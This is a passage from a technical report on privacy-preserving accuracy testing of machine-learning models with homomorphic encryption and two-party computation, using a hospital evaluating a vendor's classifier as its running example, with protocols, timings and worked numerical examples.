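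The CryptoNets layout uses one ciphertext per pixel position. According to *CaRENets* (2019), each ciphertext has 8,192 slots, and ciphertext i holds pixel i of 8,192 different images. A batch of 8,192 MNIST images therefore fits into 784 ciphertexts. To compute a weighted sum of 25 pixels, the owner multiplies 25 ciphertexts by 25 weights and adds the results, which gives the sum for every image at once without moving values between slots.

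The owner does the same work whether the slots hold one image or thousands. *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (2018) puts the time for one CryptoNets prediction at 205 seconds. If the hospital sent 1,000 images of this size one at a time, the vendor would need 205,000 seconds, or 57 hours. Packed together, all 1,000 take the same 205 seconds, about a fifth of a second each. The 4,600 items needed for a 2-point margin would also fit into one run. (Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues reported about 59,000 predictions an hour. A full load of 8,192 images every 205 seconds would make 144,000, so the published figures probably come from different set-ups.)

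This layout is impractical for large images. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values and would need as many ciphertexts. *WHET* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes settings for deep networks in which one ciphertext can take up 24 MiB. At that size, the encrypted test set could take up more than 3 TiB even if it contained only one photograph.

At the other extreme, the verifier can put neighbouring pixels of one image into the same ciphertext. This layout needs few ciphertexts, but the owner must rotate the slots to bring neighbouring pixels together, and rotations are slow. *FEnc²* (2026) treats both layouts as special cases of one scheme. It cuts each image into square blocks and gives a formula for the block size that needs the fewest rotations. The best size depends on the layer, and larger blocks help more when the batch has more images.

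*Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026) refills empty slots during the computation. It starts with 32 CIFAR-10 images per ciphertext. ResNet-20 shrinks the images twice, each time to a quarter of the pixels, which leaves most slots empty. After each reduction, the program merges four partly empty ciphertexts into one, so the last layers process 512 images together. This cut the time per image from 29.25 seconds with a batch of 32 to 8.86 seconds.

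### What it costs in 2025 and 2026

Ke and colleagues in effect ran a small accuracy test on an Ascend 910B4, an AI processor. They encrypted 1,000 MNIST images, eight to a ciphertext, and decrypted the predictions. The network got 98.20% right, the same as without encryption, and took 19.81 milliseconds per image, or about 20 seconds in total.

Ordinary graphics cards do nearly as well on such small networks. *FEnc²* reports 0.0493 seconds per image for LeNet, another digit classifier, on an RTX A6000. On the same card, ResNet-18 took 240 seconds per photograph from ImageNet, a much larger collection, and memory limited the batch to 16 images.

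Njungle and colleagues processed their batch of 512 images in 4,540 seconds without a graphics card, on a 32-core processor with 99 GB of memory. They also report 14,531 seconds for the same batch, which the paper describes once as bootstrapping time and once as total processing time. If the second figure is the total, each image took 28 seconds.

Better hardware could make encrypted classification much faster. Kim and colleagues cite encrypted image classifiers that need 301 to 1,447 seconds per image on a single processor thread. In the worst case, this is over 30,000 times as long as without encryption. They calculate that a specialised chip they designed would need 33 to 239 milliseconds.

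Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are even harder to run on encrypted inputs because their non-linear functions are more complicated. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) ran DNAGPT, a 0.1-billion-parameter model that classifies DNA sequences. They first tried to replace every non-linear function with a polynomial. One of the model's 12 blocks ran to completion, but the set-up for the whole model did not fit into 80 GB of graphics memory. Another system, THOR, has run a complete transformer this way, so the memory problem came from the DNAGPT team's particular software and settings.

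They then had the owner of the DNA data handle each non-linear function by decrypting the values, applying the function exactly and encrypting the results again. This took 857 separate steps in each block, most of them only a decryption or only an encryption. Fresh encryption also removes the noise, so this version needed no bootstrapping. Classifying one DNA sequence took 6,683 seconds, nearly two hours, and gave the same label as without encryption. Both roles ran in one program on one machine, so that time doesn't include sending data over a network.

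This arrangement protects the DNA but not the model. The data owner sees all the values that go into each non-linear function, so it can split the network into short pieces and work out their weights by ordinary regression. Galanopoulos and colleagues say that they do not claim to keep the model confidential. Xie and colleagues had objected to a similar scheme from 2007 because it leaked information about the model. A vendor who wants to sell the model afterwards therefore cannot use this method.

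The table shows the time per input and what a test with 1,000 inputs would take at that rate.

| Model and data | Hardware | Per input | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine, flowers (Buchanan and Ali) | 2 virtual processors | 0.2 s | 3.4 minutes |
| Three-layer network, MNIST (Ke and colleagues) | 1 AI processor | 0.02 s | 20 seconds |
| LeNet, MNIST (*FEnc²*) | 1 graphics card | 0.05 s | 50 seconds |
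| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (Ke and colleagues) | 1 AI processor | 9.9 s | 2.7 hours |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (Njungle and colleagues) | 32-core processor | 8.9 s | 2.5 hours |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet (*FEnc²*) | 1 graphics card | 240 s | 2.8 days |
| DNAGPT, with the data owner's help (Galanopoulos and colleagues) | 1 graphics card | 6,683 s | 77 days |

A hospital could therefore test a small or medium image classifier overnight, and a larger one in a few days. Testing DNAGPT under encryption is not yet practical. Galanopoulos and colleagues measured its accuracy without encryption on 22,604 sequences, and running the same test with encryption would take almost five years.

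### The purchase protocol of 2020

Amorós and colleagues built encrypted prediction into a complete sale. With the vendor as seller and the hospital as buyer, the protocol has nine steps:

1. The vendor chooses the encryption parameters. The hospital cannot do this itself unless the scheme includes bootstrapping, because it doesn't know how deep the model is.
2. The vendor sends the parameters, along with instructions for arranging the data in the slots.
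3. The hospital checks that the parameters are secure enough and generates its keys.
4. It encrypts its scans m and sends them with the public keys needed for the computation.
5. The vendor runs its model f on the ciphertexts and returns the encrypted predictions.
6. The hospital decrypts f(m) and decides whether the model is good enough.
7. If it is, the hospital pays.
8. The vendor delivers a model f′.
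9. The hospital runs f′ on the same scans and checks that f′(m) = f(m).

The last step guards against a vendor that tests one model and delivers another. The vendor has never seen the scans, so it can't build a substitute that agrees with the tested model on those scans only. If a substitute labels 1% of patients differently, the chance that it matches the tested model on all 1,000 scans is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The hospital discovers a substitution only after it has paid, but Amorós and colleagues say it then has evidence against the vendor. To convince a court, it would probably also need the vendor's signature on the encrypted predictions, which the protocol does not include.

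Besides keeping the architecture hidden, HE lets the hospital go offline while the vendor computes. In 2PC, both sides would have to stay connected throughout, and the traffic would grow with the complexity of the model. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the vendor's model produces certain predictions, but the vendor would have to see the scans to make them. Amorós and colleagues also argue that the slowness of HE matters less here, since the two sides run the test only once and nobody needs an instant answer. They gave no timings, but the figures from 2026 support this argument for moderately sized image classifiers.

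They suggest saving time with weaker encryption, reasoning that the test data need to stay secret only until the two sides sign a contract. That may be true of a carmaker's street scenes, but the suggestion suits a hospital less well because patients' scans remain sensitive for decades.

Amorós and colleagues warn that a buyer could send enough queries to reconstruct the model from the answers, so the vendor should limit the number of queries or charge for each one. They say the vendor should also add extra noise to the ciphertexts it returns, or bootstrap them, so that they don't leak information about the model. They also note that nothing in the protocol stops the buyer from reselling the model after the sale.

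### The tested version and the original

Amorós and colleagues expect most vendors to convert the model into polynomials before the test, and they warn that the original will then be slightly more accurate than the version the buyer tested. The size of the gap depends on the network. Ke and colleagues measured ResNet-20's accuracy at 92.41% without encryption and 92.21% with it. On 1,024 images, Njungle and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 92.8% in the original to 92.2% in the encrypted version for ResNet-20, and from 76.5% to 74.4% for the deeper ResNet-34. If the pass mark were 75%, the encrypted ResNet-34 would fail even though the original would pass.

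The gap also makes step 9 harder. If the vendor delivers the original model, its predictions will differ from the tested ones on some scans even if the vendor is honest. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many differences to allow, and a dishonest vendor could use that allowance to deliver a slightly worse model. If the vendor instead delivers the polynomial version, the measured accuracy is that of the model the hospital receives, and the predictions should agree except where rounding changes the result of a near-tie. But the hospital then gets a less accurate model than the vendor could have supplied. A network trained with squares from the start, like the one Ke and colleagues tested on MNIST, avoids the problem because it has no other version.

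### More than a score

The hospital wanted only the model's accuracy, but in step 6 it decrypts every class score for every scan. With ten classes and 1,000 scans, that is 10,000 numbers, which it could use to train an imitation of the model. The vendor can't send back just the predicted labels, because finding the largest score requires comparisons, which are hard to do in HE. The vendor also learns nothing about the result. Only the hospital can count the matches, so it could report 0.85 instead of 0.912 to bargain down the price. Comparing the predicted and true labels in a 2PC addresses both problems, since the class scores stay hidden and the two sides compute the accuracy together.

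## Comparing predicted and true labels in a two-party computation

The vendor can hide the class scores from the hospital by adding a random mask to each score while it is still encrypted. The hospital then decrypts only masked scores, so it can't tell which class the model predicted. The vendor knows the masks but can't read the scores or the diagnoses. Together, the two sides have the data needed to count the correct predictions, and a 2PC lets them count without revealing their data to each other.

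### The combined protocol

1. The hospital and the vendor agree on the number of test items n, the number of classes, the number of bits per score, and the output. The output can be the number of correct predictions, or only "pass" or "fail".
2. The hospital generates its keys, encrypts its scans and sends them to the vendor with the public keys.
3. The vendor runs its model on the ciphertexts and obtains encrypted class scores z.
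4. The vendor draws a new random mask for every score, adds these masks r to the encrypted scores and returns the sums. It also adds the extra noise that protects its model.
5. The hospital decrypts the sums and obtains z + r.
6. The two sides start a 2PC. The hospital enters z + r and the true labels y, and the vendor enters r.
7. For each scan, the 2PC subtracts the masks, finds the class with the largest score and compares it with the true label. The result is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not.
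8. The 2PC adds up these bits and outputs the total, or compares the total with the pass mark and outputs "pass" or "fail".

If the scores are integers modulo p, the total is

C = Σᵢ [ argmaxⱼ ((zᵢⱼ + rᵢⱼ) − rᵢⱼ mod p) = yᵢ ]

where j runs over the classes, and the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The accuracy is C/n.

Steps 4 and 5 turn each encrypted score into two secret shares, the masked score and the mask. Systems for deep networks use the same conversion to alternate between HE and 2PC at every layer. This protocol uses it only once, after the last layer.

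| | Hospital | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | Sees them | Encrypted only |
| True labels | Sees them | Hidden |
| Model weights | Hidden | Sees them |
| Masks | Hidden | Sees them |
| Class scores | Masked only | Encrypted only |
| Predicted labels | Hidden | Hidden |
| Which predictions were correct | Hidden | Hidden |
| Number correct, or pass/fail | Sees it | Sees it |

If the 2PC uses a garbled circuit, the vendor can prepare it and the hospital can evaluate it. The hospital gets one key for each bit of the output and sends these keys to the vendor. It can't report 0.85 when the true result is 0.912, because it never obtained the keys for the output bits that differ.

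### Two scans worked by hand

Suppose the model has three classes and its scores are integers modulo 101. For scan A, the scores are z = (12, 45, 7), so the model predicts class 2. The vendor draws the masks r = (70, 88, 15), and the hospital decrypts

z + r = (82, 133, 22), which reduces to (82, 32, 22)

The largest masked score is 82, in the first position. If the hospital used the masked scores to find the predicted class, it would get class 1 and count a correct prediction as an error, since the true class is 2. The 2PC subtracts the masks to get (12, −56, 7), then adds 101 to the negative number to recover the original 45. Class 2 has the largest score and matches the true label, so the bit is 1.

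For scan B, the scores are (30, 9, 28), the masks are (99, 5, 60) and the true class is 3. The hospital sees (28, 14, 88), which wrongly suggests that the model predicted class 3 and was correct. The 2PC removes the masks and finds that the first score, 30, is the largest, so the model predicted class 1 and the bit is 0.

The 2PC outputs a total of 1 out of 2. The hospital would have gotten the same total from the masked scores, but only by coincidence, because both bits would have been wrong.

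The masks hide the scores completely because each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The hospital's numbers for scan A could equally have come from the scores (60, 10, 5) and the masks (22, 22, 17), in which case the model would have predicted class 1. As in the multiplication of shared secrets, each mask can be used safely only once.

Unlike this example, CKKS does not wrap around at a fixed modulus, so its masks must be far larger than the scores. The sum of a 20-bit score and a 60-bit mask reveals practically nothing about the score.

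The protocol relies on the hospital to enter the numbers it decrypted. For scan A, a hospital that wanted to push down the price could lower the masked score of the true class, class 2, by 40, from 32 to 93 modulo 101. After removing the mask, the 2PC would get a score of 5 instead of 45 and count a correct prediction as an error. The hospital could do this without knowing the score or the mask. Even a 2PC secure against malicious parties would not prevent it, since parties can still enter false inputs. The vendor would have to authenticate the masked scores, for instance with an encrypted checksum that the 2PC verifies.

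### What the comparison costs

Suppose the model has ten classes and each score has 20 bits. Subtracting two 20-bit numbers takes about 20 AND gates, and so does comparing them or selecting one of them. To find the largest score, the circuit makes nine comparisons, each time keeping the larger score and its class number. The numbers of gates for one scan are roughly:

| Task | AND gates |
|---|---|
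| Subtract ten masks | 200 |
| Make nine comparisons | 180 |
| Keep the larger score each time | 180 |
| Keep its four-bit class number | 36 |
| Compare the predicted and true labels | 3 |
| Add the bit to the total | 1 |
| Total | 600 |

At 32 bytes per AND gate, the garbled circuit takes about 19 kB per scan, or 19 MB for 1,000 scans and 88 MB for the 4,600 needed for a 2-point margin. The hospital also needs 204 oblivious transfers per scan, one for each bit of its masked scores and true label. With OT extension, these transfers and the keys for the vendor's masks add roughly 13 kB per scan. The total traffic for 1,000 scans is about 32 MB, which takes under three seconds to send at 100 megabits per second.

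These figures assume masks modulo 2²⁰, where a subtraction that goes below zero wraps around automatically. Packed BFV needs a prime modulus, so the circuit has to add the modulus back whenever a subtraction goes below zero, which takes about 200 more gates per scan.

Prediction usually takes much longer than the comparison. Encrypted ResNet-20 needs about 2.5 hours for 1,000 small photographs, so the few seconds that the comparison adds are negligible. They are noticeable only with very small models, such as the three-layer digit network that classifies 1,000 images in 20 seconds. Even a linear model can take longer than the comparison if it has many inputs. *Scalable privacy-preserving cancer type prediction with homomorphic encryption* (2022) reports 35.5 seconds of encrypted computation on a 24-core processor for a model with more than 40,000 features.

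The vendor could avoid the 2PC by finding the largest score under HE, but this is slow. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) describes a system that applies one encrypted linear layer to encrypted inputs and then finds the largest score, also under encryption. One prediction took 443 to 1,713 seconds on a single processor core for tasks with 4 to 100 classes. Finding the largest score is the most demanding part. A garbled circuit for 100 classes would need about 6,700 AND gates, or 214 kB.

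Running the whole model in a joint computation requires far more traffic than running only the comparison circuit. For ResNet50, a 50-layer photograph classifier, *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports 8.7 minutes and 10.1 GiB per photograph, though some of that time and traffic comes from protecting against a malicious model owner. For 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, the comparison circuit would need about 70,000 AND gates and 2.2 MB per photograph, nearly 5,000 times less traffic.

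### An implementation from 2019

*Proof of Federated Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes a blockchain that combines HE prediction with a garbled-circuit comparison. In Bitcoin, computers compete to solve puzzles that have no other use, and the winner may add the next block of transactions. In the proposed design, groups of computers called pools compete to train a useful model instead. A requester publishes a task and keeps the test set secret, and the pool with the most accurate model wins. Each pool must keep its model secret until the round ends, or its rivals could copy it.

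The requester corresponds to the hospital and the pool to the vendor, but their protocol uses encryption only for the first layer of the network. The requester sends encrypted inputs, and the pool computes encrypted weighted sums, then masks and returns them. The requester decrypts the masked sums and sends them back unencrypted. The pool then subtracts its masks and runs the rest of the network on unencrypted numbers.

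This makes prediction very fast, but the pool sees every first-layer sum and every predicted label. In the network that Qu and colleagues analysed, 256 inputs feed into 16 nodes, so the pool learns 16 weighted sums about each test item. A malicious pool could choose weights that make each node copy one input. After 16 such runs, it would have the entire test set apart from the labels, so the method could not be used for patients' scans.

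The model's weights are also exposed to the requester. The pool puts encrypted weights into its block so that other participants can check the result. The first-layer computation works only if those weights are encrypted under the requester's key, so the requester can decrypt them.

For the comparison, the pool prepares a garbled circuit from its predicted labels, and the requester evaluates it with the true labels. The requester returns the encoded total, which the pool decodes and publishes. For I test items, Qu and colleagues count

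I + I·⌈log₂ I⌉/2

gates that require garbled tables. With 10,000 items this is 80,000 gates, or eight per item. They allow only one gate to compare two labels, whereas four-bit labels need three, but their allowance for the addition is generous enough to cover the difference. The circuit in the full protocol needs about 600 gates because it also has to remove the masks and find the largest score. The vendor and the hospital thus pay for some 590 extra gates per item to keep the scores and predicted labels hidden from both of them.

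In simulations, checking one model's accuracy on 10,000 items took 1.65 to 1.7 seconds, so comparing and counting thousands of labels is fast enough to be practical. A protocol that encrypts the whole network would not be this fast.

### Counting for several models at once

Hospitals can use federated learning to train a model together without pooling their patients' data. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients, and a server combines the copies. The hospitals may then want to know how much each contributed. Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2023), in *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, measure this with the Shapley value, which averages the improvement a participant brings to every possible group of the others. Five hospitals can form 31 groups, so they have to measure the accuracy of up to 31 combined models in each round of training. Both the models and the test data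 have to stay secret.

The HESV protocol encrypts both the model and the test set. The server computes the weighted sums, and hospitals take turns decrypting them and applying the non-linear functions. One hospital encrypts the predicted labels, and the server subtracts these from the encrypted true labels. Another hospital decrypts the differences, counts those smaller than 0.5 and tells the server the total. It uses this threshold instead of checking for exact zeros because the CKKS encryption scheme gives approximate results.

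The server learns only the total, but the hospital that does the counting sees the difference between the true and predicted labels for every item. If the labels run from 0 to 9, a difference of 9 can only mean the true label was 9 and the model predicted 0. A garbled circuit would hide these differences.

SecSV, which Zheng and colleagues presented alongside HESV, encrypts the models but splits the test data into secret shares held by two servers. Each server then only has to multiply encrypted weights by unencrypted numbers, which saves a lot of time. The servers must not collude, and one of them learns which items each model got right. If two models both classify an item correctly, SecSV can skip that item when testing their combination, because it assumes the combination will classify it correctly too. Zheng and colleagues proved that this assumption always holds for linear classifiers,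 and they found few exceptions for other models in experiments.

On the MNIST handwritten digits, calculating all the contributions took HESV 76 hours and SecSV 11 hours. Skipping items cut this to about 3 hours. These times cover many models, so they don't show how long a single accuracy test would take.

A hospital and a vendor can't use these protocols by themselves as they stand. Zheng and colleagues require at least four participants, partly so that no one sees both the inputs and the outputs of a layer, as the data owner did with DNAGPT. They note that computing the non-linear functions in garbled circuits would remove this requirement.

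The participants can also keep the count secret. In HE-OFT, several organisations adapt a public model together and have to choose between two versions of the result. Each organisation sets aside some labelled examples and sends each true label as an encrypted list, with a 1 in the position of the true class and 0 everywhere else. The server multiplies this list by the encrypted scores, which leaves only the score of the true class. It then checks, still under encryption, whether this equals the largest score. For scan B, the list would be (0, 0, 1), which selects the score 28. The largest score is 30, so the prediction is wrong.

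The server adds up the correct predictions for each class and weights the classes by how common they are among all the organisations' data:

E = Σ_c p_c·a_c

where p_c is the share of class c and a_c the accuracy on that class. Finally, it compares the encrypted values of E for the two versions. The organisations jointly decrypt only which version won, so none of them learns either accuracy.

With homomorphic encryption (HE), 1,000 comparisons took 17.5 minutes for five organisations and 100 classes. The measured run was slightly simpler than the full protocol because it picked out the true class without encrypting the label. A garbled circuit needs only about 20,000 AND gates, or 640 kB, for 1,000 comparisons of 20-bit numbers. The advantage of HE is that the server can work on data from many organisations while the model stays encrypted for all of them.

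Kanpak and colleagues first tried a method without the weighting, which had each organisation vote for the version that scored better on its own examples. This picked the better version in only 8 of 27 cases, against 23 for the weighted estimate. One of the two versions includes a part that each organisation trains on its own data. That version's accuracy was on average 28 points higher on the same organisation's held-out examples than on the full range of data. Our hospital could similarly overestimate a model's accuracy if it tested the model only on the kind of patients the model was trained on.

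### When only the counts need protection

Some verifiers may hold the model and can then compute the predictions without encryption, so the cryptography only has to protect the totals. *FHAUC* (Baykara, Ünal and Akgün, 2024) uses this arrangement for federated learning, where every participant has the finished model but some have too few patients to test it reliably alone.

Some two-party computations measure the AUC (area under the ROC curve) instead of accuracy. If only 5% of patients are ill, a model that calls everyone healthy has an accuracy of 0.95 even though it identifies none of the ill patients. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A model that gives everyone the same score therefore has an AUC of 0.5.

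Each participant runs the model on its own patients and tries out a list of thresholds above which a score counts as "ill". For each threshold, it counts how many ill and how many healthy patients exceed it, and then encrypts figures derived from these counts. A server, the aggregator, combines the figures into an encrypted numerator u and denominator v. The AUC is u/v, but HE handles division poorly, so the aggregator picks two random numbers c and d and sends the participants encrypted versions of

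u·d + v·c and v·d

together with the unencrypted ratio c/d. The participants decrypt both values, divide one by the other and subtract c/d, which leaves u/v. If u = 3, v = 4, c = 6 and d = 2, they decrypt 30 and 8 and calculate 30/8 − 3 = 0.75. The random numbers hide u and v, which would reveal something about the other participants' patients.

The aggregator takes 0.68 seconds for 100 participants on a single processor core. The number of patients doesn't affect this time, because the participants encrypt counts rather than individual records. A second version detects an aggregator that computes the wrong result. The participants run the computation twice with different masks and compare the answers, which takes about twice as long.

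An older method protected the counts with random noise instead of encryption. It worked well on hundreds of thousands of items, but on 100 items Baykara and colleagues got an average AUC of 113 with one setting, even though AUC cannot exceed 1. Few hospitals have test sets large enough to keep that much noise from distorting the result.

Sometimes a model owner has test data and true labels but doesn't know which demographic groups the people in the data belong to. A US agency in this position might want to know whether its model is equally accurate for each group. xD, a team at the US Census Bureau, demonstrated a solution in *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025). The agency tests its own model and records a 1 for each person the model classified correctly and a 0 for everyone else. The Census Bureau has a list of the people in each group.

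The two sides match their records with Private Join and Compute, an open-source protocol from Google. Each side encrypts the identifiers with its own key, and the result is the same whichever side encrypts first. Once both sides have encrypted all the identifiers, equal identifiers have equal ciphertexts, so the sides can match them without learning whose they are. Both sides learn N, the number of people on both lists, and the agency also learns K, the number of those people who have a 1. If N is 200 and K is 174, the model's accuracy for that group is 0.87. The agency repeats the computation for every group.

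The demonstration used public data. The method doesn't protect a test set from the model owner, because the agency has all the test items, labels and predictions. The Census Bureau would also have to trust the agency's column of ones and zeros. But a hospital could use the same matching if its diagnoses and its patients' demographic data were in different places.

### Testing a model before anyone trains it

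A model owner may want to know how much someone else's data would improve the model's accuracy. Asghar, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Private Assurance of the Value of Collaboration via Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, give the example of two antivirus companies. One has a model and a secret test set. The other has a large collection of malware labeled by human experts and wants to show that the labels are useful before handing them over. Both companies can see the programs themselves, so only the labels are encrypted.

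The model owner trains on both collections. Whenever it needs the other company's labels to adjust the model, it computes the adjustment under HE, adds a random mask and sends the result to the label owner. The label owner contributes random noise, decrypts the masked result and sends it back. The model owner then removes its mask, but the noise remains, so it can't work out individual labels. After training, it measures the model's accuracy on its own test set without encryption.

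The label owner chooses the amount of noise so that the new model is better than the old one but worse than it would be with the exact labels, which gives the other company a reason to sign the contract. On a dataset of 150 flowers, accuracy was 72.9% before the collaboration, 78.2% with one noise setting and 84.7% without noise. Training took about 4,200 seconds, most of which the label owner spent encrypting noise that it could have prepared beforehand.

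Asghar and colleagues also consider a label owner with no expertise, whose labels are unrelated to the programs. They advise testing on equal numbers from each class, because otherwise worthless labels that put every program in the most common class could appear to improve the model. Their protocol assumes that both companies are semi-honest.

*SecDVA* (2026) addresses a similar sale but protects against malicious parties. The seller first commits to the dataset. The two sides then secret-share the dataset, the buyer's model and the buyer's test set, and train an updated model in a joint computation with an agreed number of steps. The protocol measures the model's performance before and after training and reveals only the difference to both sides, so neither side gets the updated model. For example, if accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.93, they learn that it improved by 0.03.

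The table compares what each method reveals with what it keeps hidden.

| Method | Result and who learns it | Hidden, and from whom | What someone still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mask-and-compare protocol | Number correct or pass/fail: both sides | Weights from the verifier; test set from the owner; scores and predicted labels from both | Nothing about individual predictions |
| Qu and colleagues | Number correct: the pool, which publishes it | True labels from the pool; predicted labels from the requester | The pool sees first-layer sums and predicted labels |
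| HESV (Zheng and colleagues) | Number correct: the server | Models and test data from the server | Helping hospitals see layer outputs and label differences |
| SecSV (Zheng and colleagues) | Number correct: one server | Models and test data from both servers | One server sees which items were correct; helping hospitals see layer outputs |
| Kanpak and colleagues | Better of two versions: everyone | Accuracies and shared model from everyone; examples from all but their owner | The number of examples each organisation holds |
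| Baykara and colleagues | AUC: all participants | Patient data from the other participants; data and AUC from the aggregator | All participants have the model |
| xD | Group size: both; number correct: the model owner | Group membership from the model owner; individual results from the Census Bureau | The model owner sees all test items, labels and predictions |
| Asghar and colleagues | Whether accuracy improves: both | Labels from the model owner; original model and test set from the label owner | The model owner sees noisy adjustments and the resulting model |
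| *SecDVA* | Change in performance: both | Dataset from the buyer; model and test set from the seller; updated model from both | Nothing about individual predictions |

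## 2020 to 2022: deep networks and the hospital trials

The mask-and-compare protocol runs the whole model under HE, so a deep network needs repeated bootstrapping and polynomials in place of ReLU. Many systems instead switch between HE and 2PC at every layer. HE computes the weighted sums, and 2PC computes ReLU and pooling. Between these steps, the two sides hold each value only as secret shares. *Jaguar* (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes bootstrapping unnecessary, because a ciphertext only has to last for one layer.

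2PC's greater advantage for measuring accuracy is that it can compute ReLU exactly. The vendor can submit the network it means to sell instead of a polynomial version, which for ResNet-34 was about two percentage points less accurate.

### One layer, step by step

Suppose the hospital and the vendor compute modulo 101, with 51 to 100 representing −50 to −1. A layer takes two values, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ and −x₁ + 2x₂, and applies ReLU to both results. Neither side knows x₁ or x₂. The hospital holds the shares 40 and 90, and the vendor holds 64 and 16.

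1. The hospital encrypts 40 and 90 and sends the ciphertexts to the vendor.
2. The vendor adds its own shares under encryption. It now has ciphertexts of 3 and 5 but can't read them.
3. It applies its weights and obtains ciphertexts of −9 (stored as 92) and 7.
4. It draws the random masks 30 and 55, subtracts them from the encrypted sums and returns the results. It keeps the masks as its new shares.
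5. The hospital decrypts 62 and 53, which are its new shares.
6. The two sides enter their shares into a 2PC that computes ReLU. It turns −9 into 0 and leaves 7 unchanged, but gives out the results only as fresh shares, for instance 17 and 84 for the 0, and 29 and 79 for the 7.

The next layer takes these shares as input. Neither the hospital nor the vendor learns that the first value was negative, whereas the data owner in the DNAGPT experiment saw such values unmasked.

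After the last layer, the class scores are already split into shares between the two parties, who can feed them directly into the circuit that finds the predicted label and compares it with the true one.

Oblivious transfer can replace HE in the weighted sums. Suppose the vendor has the weight 6 and the hospital has the number 5, which is 101 in binary. The vendor picks three random numbers, say 10, 20 and 30, and offers three pairs of messages: 10 or 10 + 6, 20 or 20 + 12, and 30 or 30 + 24. From each pair, the hospital takes the second message if the matching bit of its number is 1 and the first if it is 0. It gets 16, 20 and 54, which add up to 90. The vendor's share is −60, and the two shares add up to 30, which is 6 × 5.

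Oblivious transfer takes less computation than HE but far more traffic. With HE, the traffic depends only on the size of a layer's input and output, not on the number of multiplications between them. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image classifier. On a local network, oblivious transfer took 371 seconds per image and HE took 463 seconds. Between Europe and the United States, oblivious transfer took 2,258 seconds and HE took 1,125, because oblivious transfer sent 217 GiB and HE only 36 GiB.

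### DELPHI, CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah

Three systems made this approach fast enough for large image classifiers. The first was DELPHI (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020), designed to answer the customer quickly by doing the encrypted work before the customer's input arrives. To compute −x₁ + 2x₂, for example, the hospital encrypts two random numbers in advance, such as 10 and 20. The vendor applies its weights to get an encrypted 30, subtracts a mask of 12 and returns the result, which the hospital decrypts as 18. Once the real values, 3 and 5, are available, the hospital subtracts the random numbers from them and sends only the differences, −7 and −15. The vendor applies its weights to these without encryption, gets −23, and adds the 12 to get −11. The shares 18 and −11 add up to the answer, 7.

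Mishra and colleagues reported that their system, DELPHI, made predictions 22 times faster than the best earlier system. DELPHI does part of the work before the input arrives, but this doesn't reduce the total work. Rathee and colleagues found that the linear layers of a 32-layer network took DELPHI less than 0.1 seconds after the input arrived, but 15.9 seconds including the preparation. A hospital estimating the time for 1,000 scans has to include the preparation, since each scan needs new random numbers.

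DELPHI computed ReLU with garbled circuits, which took most of the time. CrypTFlow2 replaced them with a more efficient way to test whether a number is negative when it is split into two shares, one held by each side. The test checks whether the shares add up to more than some limit, or equivalently, whether one share is larger than the limit minus the other. Cryptographers call this comparison the millionaires' problem, after two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth.

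CrypTFlow2 compares two numbers by splitting them repeatedly into blocks, until each block is only a few bits long. To compare 4,271 with 4,308, for example, it is enough to compare 42 with 43, because the last two digits matter only if the first two are the same. For each block, one side prepares the answer for every value the other side's block could have, and the other side picks the right answer by oblivious transfer. The two sides then combine the answers, which they hold only as shares. A ReLU on a 32-bit number takes as little as 3,298 bits of traffic, compared with 32,256 for a garbled circuit, but it needs seven rounds of messages instead of two. On the networks that DELPHI's designers had used, CrypTFlow2 computed the non-linear layers 22 to 30 times faster.

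CrypTFlow2 also removed a source of wrong predictions. Both HE and 2PC store fractions as whole numbers, so with two decimal places, 1.25 becomes 125 and 0.50 becomes 50. Their product is 6,250, which stands for 0.6250, so the two sides have to divide it by 100 to return to two decimal places before the next layer. Many earlier systems had each side divide its own share, which is quick but can make the last digit wrong, and occasionally the whole result. Over dozens of layers, these errors can change a prediction. CrypTFlow2 uses extra communication to divide exactly, so its results are bit-for-bit identical to those of the same whole-number calculation without encryption.

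Cheetah, which Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Cheetah*, presented two years later, made the HE step faster. It avoids the slow rotations of packed ciphertexts by storing the values as the coefficients of a polynomial. To compute −x₁ + 2x₂ for the values 3 and 5, the vendor multiplies two polynomials:

(3 + 5X) · (2 − X) = 6 + 7X − 5X²

The coefficient of X is 3·(−1) + 5·2 = 7, which is the required sum. The other coefficients are by-products that the vendor must hide. Huang and colleagues ran ResNet-50, a 50-layer photograph classifier, over a long-distance connection in less than 2.5 minutes, using 2.3 GB of traffic. They reported that this was about 5.6 times faster than CrypTFlow2 and used 12.9 times less traffic.

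### What the two sides give up

In the alternating method, the hospital must stay online, which it doesn't have to do with HE alone, because every ReLU needs messages from both sides. Distance also slows the computation. CrypTFlow2's HE version took 42 seconds to compute the ReLU layers of DenseNet-121 on a local network and 256 seconds across the Atlantic.

The vendor also has to disclose the network's architecture, including the number of layers and the number of values each produces. CrypTFlow2 hides slightly more when it uses homomorphic encryption, including filter sizes and whether a layer is convolutional. But Rathee and colleagues note that even the number of bits chosen for the calculation reveals something about the weights. Disclosing the architecture matters little for a vendor using a standard network such as DenseNet-121, but it may rule out the method for a vendor whose main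 asset is an unusual design.

All three systems assume that both sides are semi-honest, so they need further protection against a vendor that departs from the protocol.

### The chest X-ray study of 2021

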